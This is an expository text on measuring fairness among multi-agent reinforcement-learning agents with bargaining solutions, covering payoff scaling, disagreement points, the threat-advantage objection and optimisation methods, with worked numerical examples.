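### Units, shaping terms and the people behind the agents

Training reward is the obvious measure of an agent's payoff, but its scale is arbitrary and affects the egalitarian and utilitarian outcomes. In the earlier example, the payoff set has corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0). Doubling agent 2's reward changes these to (0, 10), (4, 8) and (10, 0). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still select the same joint policies. The egalitarian solution moves to (5.71, 5.71), which is (5.71, 2.86) in the old units, so agent 2 gets less than the 4 it had before. The utilitarian outcome moves in agent 2's favour, from (10, 0) to what was (4, 4).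 Other multipliers would put the egalitarian solution anywhere on the frontier, so "equal gains" is meaningful only if the choice of units is justified.

A common remedy is to divide each agent's gain by its greatest possible gain, so that both scales run from 0 to 1. Both agents then have the same greatest gain, so the egalitarian solution is the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and an evaluator needs to report only one of them. In the example, the ideal payoffs are 10 and 5, so normalising doubles agent 2's payoffs relative to agent 1's. This is why the doubling above led to the Kalai–Smorodinsky point.

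Adding normalised payoffs can leave an agent worse off than it would be on its own, which is also the main defect of a plain sum. For instance, if agent 1 could earn 5 alone, the largest normalised sum would still be at (4, 4), giving agent 1 only 4. Treutlein (2023) argues against normalised sums for this reason in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

Rewards may also include shaping terms, which developers add to guide learning. In the potential-based kind that Garrido-Merchán describes, the developer rates every state, for instance by minus the distance to a goal, and rewards the agent for improvements in the rating. Over an episode, these bonuses add up to the final rating minus the starting rating. If the rating counts as zero when the episode ends, an agent that starts at distance 2 gets 2 extra under every joint policy. Its gain is unchanged if the disagreement payoff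 includes the same 2. Baumann notes that theorists commonly normalise payoffs so that the disagreement point is zero, which means subtracting the real disagreement payoffs first. An evaluator who assumes zero without subtracting would credit agent 1 with 2 units of gain that it never made. In the running example, this moves the Nash solution from (5, 3.33) to (4, 4).

Other shaping terms change the game. Garrido-Merchán's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives the sum of both rewards, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. He accepts that this may be good engineering but wants developers to report it as a change to the problem. Summing the rewards also makes a fairness score useless, because both agents always have the same payoff and every division looks equal, even one in which a single agent collects everything. The evaluator should therefore log the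 rewards without these terms, even if the agents trained on them.

Even an unshaped reward may be a poor measure of what an agent's user gets. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language-model agents bargain over goods such as a kilogram of rice, and each side's payoff is the difference between the price and its own valuation. Suppose the rice is worth $1.50 to the seller and $2.70 to the buyer, and they agree on $2.65. The seller gains $1.15 and the buyer 5 cents. If the buyer's developer had trained its agent with a bonus worth one dollar for closing any deal, the gains in reward would be 1.15 and 1.05, which looks close to an equal split even though the buyer still gains only 5 cents.

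### Can gains be compared between agents?

The egalitarian solution needs an exchange rate between the agents' payoffs, and theorists disagree about whether there can be one. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two positions. On Nash's view, equating two people's payoffs is equating meaningless numbers. The other view treats payoffs as willingness to pay on a fixed common scale. Its best-known representative is *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977), the paper behind the egalitarian solution.

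*Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) defends a position between these. It argues that bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want, so negotiation itself makes the intensities of their wants comparable. Such comparisons can serve efficiency, by maximising a total, or equity, by sharing it. For some choice of units, the Nash solution both maximises the total and divides it equally, a fact that Rachmilevitch traces to Harsanyi. In the running example, if agent 2's payoffs are multiplied by 1.5, the payoffs at every point on the edge from (4, 4) to (10, 0) sum to 10, the largest total available. The equal division on that edge is (5, 5), which in the old units is (5, 3.33), the Nash solution. The shape of the payoff set alone determines the factor of 1.5, so this doesn't show that 1.5 is the right exchange rate between the agents.

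Rachmilevitch also reinterprets scale invariance as a principle of justice. If two people divide a pie, the axiom implies that multiplying one person's willingness to pay by a constant leaves both shares unchanged. The principle is that nobody should profit from having a partner who happens to value the pie less. On that reading, an evaluator can accept that gains are comparable and still want a scale-invariant rule.

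He then asks which such rules give each agent at least the lowest of three amounts: its payoff at the utilitarian outcome, at the egalitarian solution, and at the equal-loss solution, where both agents fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount. In the running example these are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (7, 2). For two agents, a continuous and scale-invariant rule meets this condition on every payoff set exactly when it always gives each agent at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. In the example, this leaves only the frontier between (5, 3.33) and (5.71, 2.86) and a small region of slightly inefficient outcomes below it. This gives an evaluator who can't defend an exchange rate between the agents' payoffs some reason to treat the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions as the ends of a range. The result doesn't extend to three or more agents.

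Payoffs are easy to compare in a common unit when they are small sums of money for people with similar incomes. Seconds of delay work for two delivery robots at a narrow crossing, but not for a delivery robot and an ambulance. If the agents have identical roles and the same reward function, such as 1 for each apple an agent gathers, the evaluator can compare apples. A shared unit is not enough if the stakes differ greatly. A ten-dollar gain is trivial to a large firm but may be a day's food for a poor household. When the rewards measure different things, such as one agent's speed and another's safety, the egalitarian score depends on an exchange rate that the evaluator should publish and vary.

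### Candidates for the disagreement point

Moving the disagreement point changes all three solutions, including Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, which don't depend on the units of each agent's payoff. Suppose agent 1 in the running example can earn 2 without cooperating and agent 2 still gets 0.

| Solution | From (0, 0) | From (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (5.2, 3.2) |
| Nash | (5, 3.33) | (6, 2.67) |
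| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5.71, 2.86) | (6.34, 2.44) |

Agent 2 loses under every rule, although its own disagreement payoff has not changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves least because agent 1's greatest possible gain shrinks from 10 to 8, so a given gain is now a larger fraction of it. Agent 2's ideal payoff also falls, from 5 to 4.5, because outcomes that give agent 1 less than 2 no longer count.

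A simulated environment may have no event that counts as disagreement, and evaluators have several candidates for the disagreement point. Chaitanya, Sharma and Mukherji (2015), in *Learning Equilibria of a Stochastic Game on Gaussian Interference Channels*, call the choice of this point a major problem in computing a bargaining solution.

One possible disagreement point is the payoff each agent can guarantee itself against hostile partners. To find it, the evaluator looks for the policy with the best worst-case payoff over everything the others might do. For a small game, this is a linear program. In a simulator, the evaluator can train the partners on the negative of the agent's reward while the agent trains on its own reward. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the first agent can secure an average of 1.33 by choosing B one time in three, and the second can secure 0.67 by choosing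 B two times in three. Both figures are higher than the mismatch payoff of 0 used earlier as the disagreement point. Changing the disagreement point to (1.33, 0.67) leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions at the fair coin but moves the egalitarian solution from (2, 2) to (2.44, 1.78).

No agent has a reason to accept less than this baseline, which it can guarantee itself, and the figure doesn't depend on how a particular training run ended. However, the baseline assumes partners who would ruin themselves to hurt the agent. Where one agent has a weapon, such as the time-out beam in the apple-gathering experiments, the other's guaranteed payoff can be close to zero even if no trained agent would behave that way. Treutlein suggests a milder version for games in which each agent's payoff is a sum of contributions from all the agents. It assumes that the others may form any group and pursue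 any efficient compromise among themselves, but never act purely to harm the agent they left out.

A second candidate is the average payoff of selfish learners, each trained on its own reward with no mechanism to promote cooperation. This stands in for an equilibrium, which Chaitanya and colleagues describe as the more common choice of disagreement outcome. It is realistic because it estimates what would have happened anyway. But the disagreement point can then change with the learning algorithm, the random seed and the length of training. It can also make a division that arose by accident count as fair. If selfish learners in Bach or Stravinsky settle on B, the disagreement point is (4, 1), which is already on the frontier. No outcome improves on it for both agents, so all three solutions are (4, 1).

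This baseline has another weakness when there are three or more agents. Treutlein gives an example in which three selfish agents get (5, 5, 15) and could all do better by cooperating, at (6, 6, 17). But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which reduces agent 3's payoff to 5. Agent 3 gets 15 in the baseline only because the other two fail to cooperate. Any agreement that guarantees agent 3 that much gives agents 1 and 2 a reason to leave, so no stable agreement exists above the baseline. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the selfish equilibrium as the disagreement point.

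A third candidate is a default in which the agents do nothing or follow a fixed simple rule. Chaitanya and colleagues use such a rule for radio transmitters that interfere with one another, where an agent's payoff is its probability of getting a message through. Each transmitter saves its highest power for the channel condition that occurs most often, and its average success over a trial period becomes its disagreement payoff. They also consider zero for everyone and a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal advises each agent and none gains by ignoring the advice, but the agents would have to compute that equilibrium before they could start on the bargaining problem. A fixed default takes little computation and anyone can reproduce it, but it may have little to do with what the agents would do if they failed to cooperate. For example, standing still might be harmless for one robot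 but leave another blocking a road, and that difference would affect the fairness score.

Negotiation environments often specify a walk-away payoff. In *Used Car Salesbots?* both agents get zero if they reach no deal within a fixed number of rounds. Since their payoffs are linear in the price, the Nash solution is the price halfway between the two valuations, or $2.10 for the rice above, and the other two solutions give the same price. A walk-away payoff set by the rules is the easiest baseline to defend as a description of the game, but it may not match what the people involved could get elsewhere. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) uses the term BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, for what a party expects to get if the other refuses to cooperate. If the buyer can get the same rice at another shop for $2.30, walking away is worth 40 cents to the buyer, and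 the midpoint price falls from $2.10 to $1.90.

The last candidate, the worst feasible agreement, sets each agent's disagreement payoff to the lowest it would get under any contract on the menu. A study of language-model agents that negotiate the purchase of a car uses this baseline. The evaluator needs only the list of contracts, and no agreement can give an agent a negative gain. But the list doesn't show what happens if talks fail, and each agent's worst case usually comes from a different contract. This baseline also makes the disagreement point depend on contracts that nobody would sign. If the menu is the efficient outcomes of the running example, the worst cases are 0 and 0. Removing every contract that gives agent 1 more than 6 raises agent 2's worst case to 2.67 and moves the Nash solution from (5, 3.33) to (4, 4), although (5, 3.33) is still on the menu. With a fixed disagreement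 point, independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out such a move.

### The threat-advantage objection

Under all three rules, an agent gains from having a better fallback, and it can improve its relative position by making the other's fallback worse. Nash modeled this in 1953 by having the bargainers first choose what each will do if talks fail, knowing that these threats will set the disagreement point.

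Treutlein gives a two-agent example. Both agents get 3 at the equilibrium without cooperation, and with (3, 3) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4). But agent 2 also has a hostile action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and agent 1's to −3. With (−3, 2) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution becomes (2.5, 4.75). Agent 1 then gets less than it would without cooperation, even though agent 2 never has to carry out the threat.

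The guaranteed-payoff baseline is even less favorable to agent 1. Agent 1 can guarantee itself only −3, while agent 2 can guarantee itself 3 by choosing another action, and from (−3, 3) the Nash solution is (2, 5). Those two disagreement payoffs can't occur together, because agent 2 must give up its guaranteed 3 to hold agent 1 at −3. An evaluator who chose this baseline to be cautious and neutral would therefore count the harm that agent 2's threat does to agent 1, but not what agent 2 loses by carrying it out.

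The philosopher John Rawls held that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025), that a fair agreement between free and equal persons has to eliminate the bargaining advantages that history has given some of them, such as political power, wealth and native endowments. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection. Workers who would starve without a contract may agree to terrible wages, and the bargain will satisfy a rule that measures gains from starvation, but the workers' acceptance doesn't make the outcome desirable.

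The objection is mainly to the disagreement point, since the same formula gives (4, 4) or (2.5, 4.75) depending on which disagreement point is used. Fisher and McClennen reach a compatible conclusion about Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only when they benefit the worst-off. They argue that bargaining can lead to the distribution this principle selects, but only in a model that doesn't rest on threat advantage.

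David Gauthier replied in *Morals by Agreement* by constraining the baseline morally. He argued that bargaining should start from what people would have if nobody had improved their own position by worsening someone else's. In Treutlein's example, this excludes the hostile action and restores (3, 3). Gauthier also argued that people have a self-interested reason to insist on fair terms. As Koons (1994) presents the argument, less scrupulous partners will push someone who goes along with any beneficial agreement down to a pittance, while someone who complies only with fair agreements doesn't invite such treatment. Kraus and Coleman objected that holding out is rational only if one expects enough others to do the same.

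An evaluator can apply this kind of constraint to learned agents by removing harmful actions from the environment before measuring the fallback. Deciding which actions are harmful takes judgement, since the time-out beam, for instance, hurt individual agents but helped the apples recover. Treutlein adds that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome counts as the default, so applying the constraint requires a moral view that game theory doesn't provide.

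Others defend the unconstrained baseline by arguing that an agreement must respect what the parties could get without it. An agent that would do better alone has no reason to agree, however fair the terms look to an outsider. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* makes this a requirement for the policy of a jointly owned AI system and gives the example of two nations. A policy that maximised one nation's interests and ignored the other's would be Pareto optimal, but the other nation would never agree to it.

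This is a convincing argument for a floor, but the three solutions also divide the gains above the disagreement point, and that needs its own defence. When agent 1's fallback in the running example rises from 0 to 2, the old solutions already give it more than 2 (4, 5 and 5.71). They still change, because each rule now measures the gains from the new fallback. One defence is that the party with less to lose can hold out for more. That may well predict how agents will bargain, but it doesn't make the result fair. If the question is whether an agreement would survive among self-interested parties, the calculation should use their real fallbacks, including any threats they can commit to. For a judgement of fairness, it is better to start from a baseline without threats and check separately that no agent would prefer its real fallback to the agreement.

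### Checking several disagreement points

No single baseline will satisfy everyone, so an evaluator should compute the solutions from several and check whether the conclusion changes. Suppose trained agents reach (5.5, 3) in the running example, and the candidate baselines give each agent a fallback payoff of either 0 or 2.

| Disagreement point | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
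| (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (5, 3.33) | (5.71, 2.86) |
| (2, 0) | (5.2, 3.2) | (6, 2.67) | (6.34, 2.44) |
| (0, 2) | (2.4, 4.4) | (4, 4) | (4.26, 3.83) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (4.5, 3.67) | (4.86, 3.43) |

The outcome favours agent 1 at every disagreement point under the egalitarian standard, because agent 1's entitlement never exceeds 5.2. Under the Nash standard, it favours agent 2 in the row where only agent 1 has a fallback and agent 1 in the other three. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, it favours agent 2 in the first two rows and agent 1 in the others. A claim that these agents treat agent 2 unfairly therefore needs an argument about the fallbacks. If the agents had reached (7, 2), the outcome would favour agent 1 in all twelve cells, so the choice of baseline would not affect the verdict.

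The same calculation shows how accurately the evaluator has to measure the fallbacks. On the edge between (4, 4) and (10, 0), each extra unit of agent 1's fallback raises agent 1's payoff by 0.5 under the Nash solution and by 0.6 under the egalitarian solution. If training runs with different seeds give fallbacks between 0 and 2, agent 1's Nash payoff is uncertain by one unit, and a gap of half a unit between the observed outcome and the reference point means little.

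The evaluator should use at least one baseline that allows harmful actions and one that excludes them, and should also vary the exchange rate between rewards for the egalitarian solution. Each baseline has to leave both agents room to gain. If the baseline is (2, 2), the outcome (1, 1) leaves both agents worse off, but its Nash product is (−1) × (−1) = 1, which looks like a success. The evaluator should therefore check that neither gain is negative before computing the product.

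## Computing the solutions when the game is fully known

After settling the payoffs and the disagreement point, the evaluator has to find the payoff set and search it for the three solutions. If the rules of the game are fully known, this is an optimisation problem and needs no training runs. Its difficulty depends mostly on which joint policies are admissible.

### What the agents can achieve together

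A shared random signal makes the payoff set convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose the agents in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game have no shared coin and must randomise privately, choosing B with probabilities p and q. The first agent's payoff is then 4pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) and the second's is pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q). The largest Nash product falls from 4.5 to 4, and the conventions B and S both attain it. They also tie under Kalai–Smorodinsky, because each gives one agent its greatest possible gain and the other agent half of its own. The egalitarian solution is still (2, 2), the payoff from S.

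An evaluator could also admit only self-enforcing outcomes, which no agent would abandon on its own. If the agents share a signal, these are the correlated equilibria. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that, in a game given as a payoff table, the conditions for such an equilibrium are linear constraints on the joint-action probabilities. The admissible set is therefore convex, and a standard solver can maximise the Nash product over it. In Bach or Stravinsky, this restriction changes nothing, because an agent would get nothing by playing S when the coin selects B.

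In a prisoner's dilemma, restricting the payoff set to self-enforcing outcomes changes the solutions. Suppose mutual cooperation gives (3, 3), mutual defection gives (1, 1), and one-sided defection gives 5 to the defector and 0 to the other player. In a single round, only mutual defection is self-enforcing, so all three rules select it, and agents that always defect match it exactly. Measuring how much cooperation the agents missed therefore requires the larger payoff set. The self-enforcing set is useful for the narrower purpose of judging how fairly agents chose among agreements that would have held.

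Repetition makes more outcomes self-enforcing, since agents can punish a deviation later, but it also makes those outcomes harder to find. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib et al., 2022) studies agents that move around a known finite graph and care about their long-run average payoffs. Deciding whether some Nash equilibrium meets a given requirement is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the logic used to express the requirement. No known algorithm solves all large problems of either kind in reasonable time. The paper gives the same two classifications for computing outcomes that satisfy utilitarian or egalitarian welfare constraints.

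### The axioms on non-convex payoff sets

Private randomising can make symmetry and Pareto optimality incompatible, as well as breaking uniqueness. In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the conventions give payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the symmetry axiom requires equal payoffs. Without a shared coin, the best equal outcome is (1.25, 1.25), which the agents reach by each tossing a private fair coin. Both agents would do better under either convention, so no rule that selects a single outcome can satisfy both axioms. A rule can satisfy both only in a weaker sense, by selecting the two conventions together as a set.

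Nash's proof also fails, because it requires every sum of rescaled payoffs to be at most 2. In the asymmetric game, rescaling convention B to (1, 1) divides the first agent's payoffs by 4, which moves convention S to (0.5, 2), whose sum is 2.5.

Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, showed that much of the result holds without convexity. If a rule selects one outcome from every payoff set, gives every agent a positive gain, and satisfies scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must maximise a product of the gains, each raised to some fixed power. Without convexity, this product can have more than one maximiser. In the asymmetric game, B and S tie when the powers are equal, and even a slightly larger power on the first agent's gain selects B, so breaking the tie means deciding which agent to favour.

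Without the shared coin, two definitions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution give different outcomes, though they agree on a convex set with free disposal. The first picks the highest outcome that gives both agents equal fractions of their ideal gains. Here the agents reach it by tossing private fair coins, which pays (1.5, 0.75), or 37.5 per cent of each agent's ideal payoff. The second maximises the smaller fraction. It picks either convention, and each agent then gets at least 50 per cent. The second definition is better for scoring, because both agents get more under either convention than they do from the equal-fractions outcome.

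The guarantee that every agent gets at least 1/n of its greatest gain also fails. If the only outcomes are (10, 1) and (1, 9), with a disagreement point of (0, 0), both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select (10, 1). The second agent then gets only a ninth of its greatest gain. A shared lottery would raise its expected payoff under the Nash solution from 1 to 4.94.

### A finite list of outcomes

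In automated negotiation, where programs bargain over contracts, the possible outcomes often form a finite list. If lotteries over contracts are not allowed, the evaluator can find all three solutions by going through the list:

1. Compute each agent's gain from every contract, and discard contracts that give any agent a negative gain.
2. Record each agent's largest remaining gain, which is its ideal payoff minus its disagreement payoff.
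3. For each remaining contract, compute the product of the gains, the smallest gain, and the smallest fraction of a largest gain.
4. Keep every contract that attains the maximum of each quantity, and break ties in the last two by comparing the next smallest gain or fraction.

In Bill and Jack's barter, the example from Nash's paper, each of nine objects either changes hands or doesn't, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible trades. The trade in which Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 maximises both the product of the gains and the smaller of the two fractions, so it is both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Two trades tie under the egalitarian rule, with gains of (6, 7) if Jack keeps the knife and (8, 6) if he keeps the toy instead. The smaller gain in both is 6, the most that any trade allows, and comparing the larger gains selects (8, 6). With lotteries the egalitarian solution was (6.75,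 6.75), so ruling them out raises Bill's gain and lowers Jack's.

A negotiation game can be very large even when it has few possible contracts. In Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that Li and colleagues use, two agents divide five to seven items of three kinds, and each agent knows only its own values for them. The items can be divided in at most 36 ways, but the first player can face about 10¹³ distinct situations because proposals and counterproposals can be made in so many sequences. An evaluator who knows both agents' values can compute the reference points from the possible divisions alone.

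Checking every contract becomes impractical when contracts cover many issues. Ten issues with five options each give about 9.8 million contracts, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty such issues give about 95 trillion, which would take three years to check at a million per second. The problem remains hard even when preferences are simple. Suppose two agents divide a set of items, agree on the value of each item, and add up the values of what they receive. The product of their totals is largest when the totals are as nearly equal as possible. Finding the Nash solution therefore settles whether the item values can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

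The same problem is easy if the agents can agree on lotteries and payoffs add up across issues. An agent's expected payoff then depends only on the probability of each option on each issue, and it is linear in those probabilities. With twenty issues and five options per issue, the solver chooses 100 probabilities instead of 95 trillion. This shortcut fails if the value of one issue depends on how the agents settle another.

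### Programs for a known decision process

The same idea applies to environments that unfold over time. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and rewards. Here each agent has its own reward function, and a central controller sees the state and chooses all the agents' actions together. The evaluator works with the policy's occupancy measure instead of the policy itself. The occupancy measure is the set of probabilities qₕ(s, u) that at step h the process is in state s and the controller chooses joint action u.

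Let rᵢ(s, u) be agent i's reward, ρ(s) the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, u) the probability of moving to s from s′ after u. Agent i's expected payoff is

Vᵢ(q) = Σ qₕ(s, u) rᵢ(s, u), summed over all steps, states and joint actions.

This is linear in q. The numbers q describe a possible policy exactly when they satisfy three conditions:

- Σᵤ q₁(s, u) = ρ(s) for every state s;
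- Σᵤ qₕ₊₁(s, u) = Σ qₕ(s′, u) P(s | s′, u), summed over all s′ and u, for every state s and every step h before the last;
- qₕ(s, u) ≥ 0 everywhere.

The second condition makes the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of having moved into it. All three conditions are linear, so the set of valid occupancy measures, Q, is convex, and so is the payoff set. Under the policy recovered from a solution, the controller chooses u in state s at step h with probability qₕ(s, u) divided by the sum of qₕ(s, u′) over all u′. In states it never reaches, it can make any choice.

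With disagreement payoffs dᵢ and ideal payoffs aᵢ, the programs are as follows.

| To find | Maximise | Subject to |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian solution | t | Vᵢ(q) − dᵢ ≥ t for every agent i, and q in Q |
| Ideal payoff aᵢ | Vᵢ(q) | Vⱼ(q) ≥ dⱼ for every other agent j, and q in Q |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | t | Vᵢ(q) − dᵢ ≥ t(aᵢ − dᵢ) for every agent i, and q in Q |
| Nash solution | Σᵢ log(Vᵢ(q) − dᵢ) | q in Q |

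The first three rows are linear programs, which standard software solves reliably even with very many variables. The egalitarian solution takes one program, while Kalai–Smorodinsky takes one for each agent's ideal payoff and one more for the solution itself. The Nash row replaces the product with the sum of the logarithms, which has the same maximisers but is concave, so a solver can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write out the egalitarian and Nash programs for disagreement payoffs of zero, and using other payoffs changes only the constants.

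With more than two agents, the first and third programs can return a wasteful outcome, so the evaluator should fix the optimal t and solve again for the next smallest gain or fraction. If some agent cannot gain at all, the logarithm of its gain is undefined at every feasible outcome, so the Nash program has to hold that agent at its disagreement payoff and leave it out of the sum.

A small process reproduces the payoff set with corners (0, 5), (4, 4) and (10, 0). At the first step, a controller sends a shared digger to site X or site Y. Work at X gives the two agents payoffs of (10, 0). At Y, the controller chooses between a job that gives (4, 4) and one that gives (0, 5). Let x be the probability that the digger works at X, and let y and z be the probabilities that it does the first and second jobs at Y. The conditions reduce to y + z = 1 − x, and the expected payoffs are 10x + 4y and 4y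 + 5z. The egalitarian program gives x = 0, the Nash program x = 1/6 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky program x = 2/7, all with z = 0. These match the solutions computed earlier from the geometry of the set. If agent 1's fallback rises from 0 to 2, the Nash program gives x = 1/3 and the same payoffs as before, (6, 2.67).

The example also shows why the programs use occupancy measures rather than policies. Suppose one policy always goes to X but would choose the (0, 5) job at Y, and another goes to Y and chooses the (4, 4) job. Their payoffs are (10, 0) and (4, 4), which average to (7, 2). Averaging their action probabilities in each state sends the digger to Y half the time, but half of those visits then go to the (0, 5) job, so the payoffs are (6, 2.25). Averaging the occupancy measures gives payoffs of (7, 2), because neither policy ever does the (0, 5) job and so it gets no weight.

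Mandal and Gan also give an argument for the Nash product in this setting. They prove that, when every state offers at least four actions, the product of payoffs gives the only ranking of policies that satisfies Pareto optimality, anonymity, continuity and a fourth requirement. This requirement is that the ranking of any two policies depends only on the ratio of each agent's payoffs under them, which is reasonable when the disagreement payoffs are zero. Otherwise the ratios have no fixed meaning, since adding 10 to payoffs of 2 and 1 changes their ratio from 2 to about 1.09.

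The main obstacle is the number of joint actions. With 100 states, 50 steps and five actions per agent, two agents need 125,000 variables, but ten agents need about 49 billion. Mandal and Gan note that solving time grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Central control is a strong assumption. The controller observes the full state and draws a joint action at random, so it can correlate the agents' actions in every state. Agents that randomise privately can achieve only occupancy measures in which the joint action probabilities in each state are products of individual ones, and this restriction makes the problem non-convex. If each agent also sees only part of the state, the agents cannot carry out some of the controller's policies. The maximum values from these programs are then upper bounds, and agents may fall short of them because they lacked information or a common signal. An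 evaluator should state this before attributing the gap to unfairness.

### Maximising the Nash product by projected gradient

For a game given as a payoff table, Li and colleagues describe a simple alternative to a general solver. They developed it to train agents that negotiate. Let x be a probability distribution over the joint actions, and let g(x) be the sum of the logarithms of the agents' expected gains. The method starts from the uniform distribution. It repeatedly moves x a short way in the direction in which g rises fastest, then moves the result to the nearest probability distribution. It returns the best distribution it has visited.

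The direction's pull towards a joint action is the sum, over agents, of the agent's payoff from that action divided by its current expected gain, so an agent with a small gain has more influence.

In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the uniform distribution gives expected payoffs of 1.5 and 0.75. The gradient is 4/1.5 + 1/0.75 = 4 for "both choose B", 2/1.5 + 2/0.75 = 4 for "both choose S", and zero for the mismatches. A step of size 1/8 therefore raises the weights of the two conventions from 0.25 to 0.75 and leaves each mismatch at 0.25. These weights add up to 2, and subtracting 0.25 from each gives the nearest probability distribution. The method thus reaches the shared fair coin in one step, with half the weight on B, half on S and none on the mismatches.

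Convergence is much slower in the worst case. Li and colleagues prove that after t steps the best value of g found so far falls short of the maximum by at most

u N √m / (κ √(t + 1)),

where u is the largest payoff, N the number of agents, m the number of joint actions, and κ a lower limit on every agent's gain. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many. With u = 4, N = 2, m = 4 and κ = 1, guaranteeing the largest product to within about 1 per cent takes some 2.6 million steps. For large tables they also analyse a version that adjusts the probabilities by multiplication. Its guarantee replaces √m with √(2 log m), which for a million joint actions is about 5 instead of 1,000.

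The bound assumes that every joint action gives every agent a gain of at least some positive κ. Bach or Stravinsky violates this assumption because a mismatch leaves both agents at the disagreement point. The theorem's recommended step size is proportional to κ, so in this game it would be zero and the method would never move. The evaluator can fix this by excluding every distribution that violates the 1/n guarantee for convex sets, which keeps the Nash solution. In this game, the remaining distributions give the agents at least 2 and 1, so κ can be 1. However, the projection becomes more complicated, and the evaluator has to compute the ideal payoffs first.

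The method also relies on the agents having a shared signal. With one, expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities of joint actions, so the objective is concave because it is a sum of logarithms of linear functions. When agents randomise independently, the probability of a joint action is a product such as pq, and the payoffs are no longer linear in p and q. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may then not be concave and that convergence is harder to ensure.

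In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the Nash product is not concave in p and q. It is 4 at p = q = 1 and at p = q = 0, but only 1.125 halfway between them. Its slope at p = q = 0.5 is zero in both directions, so a gradient method that starts from uniform private randomising stays at (1.5, 0.75), which is worse for both agents than either convention. Starting from many random points avoids this trap, but does not guarantee that the best result is the global maximum.

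### Fairness on average and fairness in each episode

The programs so far score expected payoffs, which can hide large inequalities within single episodes. Suppose one pair of agents alternates between episodes worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), while another pair gets (4, 4) every time. The first pair averages (5, 5), which is equal and has a product of 25, compared with 16 for the second pair. But in each of the first pair's episodes, one agent gets 10 and the other gets 0, so the product is zero.

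Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, score each episode and then average the scores. Their welfare function is the geometric mean, which for two agents is the square root of the product. Taking the root can change how pairs of agents compare when scores are averaged over episodes. A pair that gets (10, 10) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise has an average product of 50, twice that of a pair that always gets (5, 5). The average geometric mean is 5 for both pairs.

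In Bach or Stravinsky, scoring each toss separately removes the advantage of the shared coin. The coin's expected payoffs have a product of 4.5, but each toss ends in B or S, and both have a product of 4. In a two-round episode, the agents can recover the advantage by playing B once and S once, which gives totals of (6, 3) and a product of 18, compared with 16 for playing the same convention twice.

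In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between applying the welfare function to expected or realised results, and between applying it at each stage or to totals over time. In their example, a controller assigns a task twice. If one agent does the task alone, it bears a cost of 10 and the other bears none. If they split it, each bears a cost of 8. The measure is the cost to the worse-off agent, so lower is better.

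| Policy | Expected, each stage | Realised, each stage | Expected totals | Realised totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Separate coin toss each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| One toss decides who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Separate tosses score as well as any policy on expected totals, but half the time they give the same agent both tasks, which shows up only in realised totals. Splitting is best on realised costs at each stage and worst on both expected and realised totals.

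Hall and colleagues find the same pattern in a simulation of a bus operator that divides four spare buses between a city and a suburb over seven days. When the controller planned for expected benefits, the two zones ended up nearly equal in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days were busy in the city, but far apart in a week when every day was busy. A controller that planned for realised totals tracked which zone was behind and compensated it, which reduced the gap in both kinds of week.

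Bargaining theory works with expected payoffs, so expected returns are the natural basis for comparing outcomes with the three solutions. They are enough when the same agents meet many times and can make up for past inequalities. Realised returns matter more if each episode involves different users, because a better result for a later user does not compensate an earlier one.

Optimising realised returns takes more computation because a good controller has to track what each agent has already received. As Hall and colleagues explain, the evaluator can add these running totals to the state and solve a linear program as before. But with rewards of 0 or 1 over 50 steps, each agent's total can take 51 values, which multiplies the number of states by up to 2,601 for two agents and up to 345 million for five.

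Fan and colleagues prove that maximising the Nash welfare of realised returns is APX-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimum on every such problem.

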